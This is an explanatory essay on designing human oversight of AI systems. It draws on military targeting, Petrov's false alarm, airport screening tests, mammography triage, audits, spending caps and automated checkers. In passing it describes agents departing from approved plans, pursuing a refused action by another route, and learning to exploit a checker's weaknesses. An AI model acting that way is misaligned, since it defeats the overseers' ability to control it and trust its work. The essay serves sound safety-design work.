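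A missile crew has little choice about how fast to decide, but commanders who strike buildings usually have more, because a building will still be there tomorrow. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). If one officer had approved those targets one after another without a break, each would have received less than 87 seconds. Fifty officers working in parallel could have spent about 72 minutes on each. The pace therefore doesn't prove that review was careless, since staff may also have examined many of the targets long before the war, but careful review would have required many people, a lot of earlier preparation or both.

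One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven was used in the campaign, but it has not been established why the strike hit the school. Newsweek and other outlets, citing US officials, have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

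Even if Amodei's first statement is true, it may explain very little. If the records described the school as a military building, an officer who read them carefully would have approved the strike too. Only a source outside those records, such as a recent image or a person who knew the street, could have revealed the mistake. If, as officials reportedly say, someone gave a warning that others ignored, the information existed and the problem was who had the authority to stop the strike. These explanations call for different remedies, and the public evidence doesn't yet favour either.

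### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The most famous argument for keeping a person in the loop is based on a Soviet officer's judgment during a missile alert. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alert.

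Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because a real American attack would have involved hundreds of missiles, and the system had reported only five. Ground radar also showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Even so, he recalled being no better than 50–50 on whether the alarm was real.

Petrov caught the kind of failure that matters most. He did so because he knew how a nuclear war would probably start, information the satellite system lacked. The case also shows why a designer might keep a human check with a poor catch rate. If a mistaken launch would kill millions, a reviewer who stops even one false alarm in five is very valuable, provided that the people relying on the reviewer don't become careless.

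The Petrov case can't show how often other officers in his position would have made the same judgement. If only 5% of officers would have rejected the alarm, there would still have been a 5% chance that the one on duty did. By the standard used earlier for clean records, a single success therefore rules out only catch rates below 5%. Petrov thought that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. Such a report would not have launched anything by itself, because the Soviet leadership still had to decide and could have waited a few minutes for the radar.

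Petrov also doubted the warning partly because the system was immature. An officer whose satellites had worked for 20 years without a false alarm would have had the same reasons to find five missiles strange, but a much weaker reason to suspect a malfunction.

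## Designs that rely less on constant human attention

Petrov had one alarm to judge and knew how much depended on it. Someone who approves hundreds of an AI's outputs a day has neither advantage. Designers can keep such a reviewer alert by deliberately inserting errors as tests, or reduce the number of cases they review by sending them the more doubtful ones. Designers can also limit the damage from mistakes that nobody notices.

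### Planted test errors

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which passengers rarely carry. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted picture.

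The planted images make threats less rare, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. They also let the airport calculate a catch rate, which it could never do from the few real threats. About 1% to 4% of bags usually have planted images, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). The European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few of the planted images.

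In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether this score reflects how well screeners find real threats. They analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

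The score overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. The rate for planted images also rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just got used to the same pictures.

Some of the planted X-ray images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images looked artificial or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. A company that plants errors among an AI's outputs would face the same problem, since reviewers might learn to spot the planted errors without getting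 better at finding real ones.

Measuring one reviewer's catch rate also takes many tests. If a company planted errors in 2.9% of outputs, matching this airport's rate for bags, a reviewer would have to check about 3,450 outputs to see 100 planted errors. A reviewer who caught 80 of them would probably have a true catch rate between 71% and 87%.

Neither airport study compared screeners who saw planted images with screeners who didn't, so neither can show that planting helps people find real threats. Some experimental evidence suggests it could. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained screeners found more banned items during a brief period when such items were common, and kept some of that improvement when the items became rare again. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter planted threats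 may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no threat was planted. They recommend keeping covert tests as well.

Planted errors are therefore better established as a way to measure review than as a way to improve it, but measurement alone can be useful. In a four-month airport study that Buser reports, screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, and their catch rate fell during a session only when they had many images to check per minute. Slowing the work might help more than shortening sessions, although EU rules limit sessions to 20 minutes.

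In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar test for people who approve AI agents' actions. A company has people judge some past cases with plenty of time, then puts the same cases into the normal stream of approvals and counts how many of the known errors reviewers catch. The gap between the two results shows how many more errors reviewers miss because of their workload. If reviewers have more work than they can do properly, Reid and colleagues want the system to slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers.

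### Sending only some cases to people

In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial by Gommers and colleagues, an AI decided which scans needed the usual two readers and which needed only one. It also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the group with AI support and 52,872 in the group with the usual two readers.

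AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. If the workload figure counts every reading equally, almost nine in ten scans had only one reader.

The latest results, from January 2026, cover interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance, because the rates imply about 82 women with interval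 cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

These rates and the share of cancers that screening detected in each group imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without. Despite roughly 80 extra detections, the AI-supported group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

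A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports halving human attention where the risk looks low, but not removing it. If the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, only one radiologist can notice the cancer, and the low score may reassure them. The trial's overall results suggest that other benefits outweighed any such misses.

Economists have tried to work out which cases should go to people at all. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fact-checking, where an AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. They made sure these probabilities were calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements with a rating of 70% really are true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the rating gets the answer right.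 A case should go to a person only if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

To estimate V(x), the researchers had 1,501 members of the public each check 30 statements with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the rating was 50%, the AI could be right only half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. When the rating was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the AI. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and give people the ones in between.

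The researchers tested this rule on about 2,000 other people. The August 2026 version of their paper also predicts what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model, assuming people respond to its ratings in the same way.

| Who decides | Correct with GPT-4o | Correct with GPT-5.6 Sol (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| A person who sees the AI's rating decides every case | 72.3% | 83.0% |
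| The AI decides confident cases and a person decides the rest | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With the better model, the share of cases sent to people drops from 45.5% to 13.9%, and their review improves overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Having a person decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three points. This supports the claim that human review adds less as AI improves, at least when members of the public are checking simple facts and every mistake counts the same.

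People in the experiment did badly on confident cases mainly because they put too much weight on their own evidence. An earlier experiment with radiologists, which Agarwal and colleagues also discuss, found a different problem. If s is the probability of disease that a radiologist's own reading suggests and x is the AI's, their final judgement p roughly followed

ln[p/(1 − p)] = 0.26 × ln[x/(1 − x)] + 0.87 × ln[s/(1 − s)]

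If the radiologist's and the AI's readings were independent and disease were as likely as not beforehand, both readings should get a weight of 1. With a weight of only 0.26 on the AI, a radiologist whose own reading gave a 50% chance of disease would treat the AI's 90% as 64%. In that experiment, radiologists did better on some cases when they couldn't see the AI's prediction.

Hiding the AI's rating from the people who judged the uncertain cases lowered overall fact-checking accuracy only slightly, from 74.9% to 74.7%. Reviewers who never see the AI's answer can't be swayed by it, whereas the doctors in the heart-sound trial who had to answer first could still switch to the AI's wrong answer afterwards.

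Sorting cases by confidence also makes errors more common among the cases people review. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 payments. It gets 45 wrong among the 9,000 it is confident about and 200 wrong among the 1,000 it is unsure about. Someone who reviews only the uncertain payments finds an error in one out of five, compared with about one in 40 if they reviewed everything. They also have ten times as long to check each payment.

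In this design, nobody reviews the 45 confident errors. These may include the most serious ones, because a skilled fraudster tries to make an invoice look routine. Calibration doesn't solve this, since an AI that is right 99.5% of the time when confident is still wrong once in 200 such cases. Confidence ratings that were accurate last year may also be inaccurate for a new kind of fraud. Reid and colleagues would therefore also have people review any action that is novel, irreversible or high-impact, whatever the AI's confidence.

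### Random audits

A company can estimate how often its AI makes confident errors by checking a random sample of the cases nobody reviewed. If the AI handles payments, for example, every unreviewed payment has the same chance of being checked, including those that look ordinary.

Suppose the AI used to get 0.1% of these payments wrong, and a software update raises the error rate to 2%. By the rule of three, a sample of 3/e payments has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error, where e is the new error rate. At 2%, the company needs to check about 150 payments. If the auditor recognises only 80% of errors, e becomes 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, and the company needs to check about 190. These sample sizes are practically the same whether the AI made 10,000 payments or a million. Smaller increases take larger samples to detect. If the update had raised the error rate to only 0.5%, even a perfect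 auditor would need to check about 600 payments.

Finding one error doesn't prove the AI has got worse. At the old error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 150 would still contain at least one error about 14% of the time, while at 2% it would contain three on average. A company that found one error could draw a second sample before suspending the system.

Auditors can be thorough because they review few cases. Spending ten minutes on each of 150 payments takes 25 hours, whereas spending two minutes on each of 10,000 takes 333 hours. Errors are still rare in the auditors' sample, so the company should plant a few there too. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished task, why it happened and where someone could have stepped in. This also tests whether anyone still understands what the agents are doing.

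Audits work because most problems repeat. If a faulty update causes 200 wrong payments, the auditor needs to find only one or two of them to uncover the cause. But an audit is likely to miss a disastrous error that happens only once. If one payment out of 10,000 sends the company's whole bank balance to a fraudster, a sample of 150 has a 1.5% chance of including it. For a 90% chance, the company would have to check 9,000 payments, which is close to the constant review that audits are meant to replace. Most audits also take place after the payments are made, too late to prevent the loss.

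### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

People can make some of the important decisions before an agent starts work. Suppose the online shop's bank lets the agent pay out no more than €500 a day, and the owner goes through the refunds once a week. However badly the agent goes wrong, the shop can pay out at most €3,500 before the owner next looks. If the bank also holds each payment for two days, the owner can cancel the most recent ones, and the limit falls to €2,500. With a daily cap C, T days between reviews and a hold of H days, the most the shop can lose before the owner steps in is

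C × (T − H)

This formula doesn't include the AI's error rate or the owner's catch rate for individual refunds. The bank's software applies the cap to every payment, even if the owner approves everything without reading it. The formula does assume that the owner recognises the problem at the weekly review, and a delay likewise helps only if someone checks before it ends.

The owner can also limit what the agent can reach. An agent that answers emails and pays refunds doesn't need to be able to delete the shop's customer records. When one agent passes work to another, Reid and colleagues recommend giving the second agent only the permissions its task requires. They also want time limits on agents, so that an agent left running after the one that started it has stopped will eventually shut down.

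The software has to enforce these limits each time the agent acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start of a task is not enough, because people must be able to stop the next action by withdrawing permission partway through.

Reviewing an agent's plan moves the decision earlier too, and programmers do reject many of Claude Code's plans. But the agent doesn't have to follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Plan review would be more reliable if the software enforced the plan. If the programmer approves changes to two files, the software could block changes to any others. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A programmer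 who refuses a command that would delete a database usually doesn't want the agent to delete it some other way.

These limits don't prevent several kinds of harm. A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from refusing legitimate refunds or putting one customer's address in an email to another. Wrong refunds of €20 can continue for months without reaching the cap. People also can't set limits on dangers they haven't thought of.

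Some actions can't be reversed, even if the company notices them immediately. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has sent data to another organisation or made a binding agreement with it, the company has to rely on cooperation, a contract or the courts to undo this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act in unfamiliar situations or take irreversible actions. The limit therefore has to stop these actions before they happen.

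Strict limits also block useful work. People then ask for exceptions, which somebody has to approve, and this brings back the approval prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem. People approve mechanically when there are too many, but if there are too few, the prompt may come after an irreversible step. Companies can also remove a limit that gets in their way, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking.

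### Automated checks before human review

Software can check every output in the same way, no matter how many it has already checked. Claude Code's automated check, for example, rejected dangerous commands at the same rate throughout long sessions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, such as whether the figures on an invoice add up.

When a person reviews outputs after a check, it matters a lot whether they review the ones that passed or the ones that were flagged. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, and the check catches 40 of them but also flags 1% of the correct outputs. Only about one in 1,000 of the outputs that passed is wrong, and the check has probably already caught the easy errors. Of the roughly 140 flagged outputs, more than one in four is wrong. A person who reviews only the flagged outputs can usefully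 clear the 100 or so false alarms, but won't find the ten errors that the check missed.

Several different checks can catch more errors than a single check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The test didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when a company combines several checks.

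The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may miss them too, since people also tend to overlook omissions. A list of what each document should contain might help both reviewers and AI systems, because missing information would leave an item unticked.

An AI that checks another AI can make the same mistakes, especially if both come from the same model. Reid and colleagues warn that the checker may also be too ready to agree with the system it checks. If developers train an agent on the checker's verdicts, the agent may learn to produce work that exploits the checker's weaknesses. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence that the work is right. A company can reduce this risk by using a check that relies on different information, such as the bank's record of past payments to a supplier,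 and by having people audit some of the outputs that the checker approved.

### Matching people's work to the kind of error

None of these designs suits every error. Audits rely on errors that repeat, so they work well for small, common mistakes. Rare but serious errors justify careful human investigation, provided something other than the AI's own confidence helps select the cases. Investigators also need regular practice without the AI. Even a very good reviewer will sometimes fail, so the main protection against irreversible disasters has to work without a reviewer.

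The categories depend on total harm as well as the size of each mistake. A €5 error that the agent repeats 10,000 times belongs in the second row of the table.

| Kind of error | Example from the shop | Main protection | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and minor | Refunding €5 too much | Automated checks and easy correction | Audit random samples, handle complaints and fix causes that recur |
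| Rare and costly | Refunding €3,000 on a forged receipt | A hold on payments, and rules that pick out large, unusual or uncertain cases | Investigate the selected cases with enough time and with evidence that doesn't come from the AI |
| Irreversible and catastrophic | Sending the whole bank balance to a fraudster | Limits that the agent cannot change, plus a second barrier that works independently | Set and test the limits in advance, and have two people separately authorise any exception |
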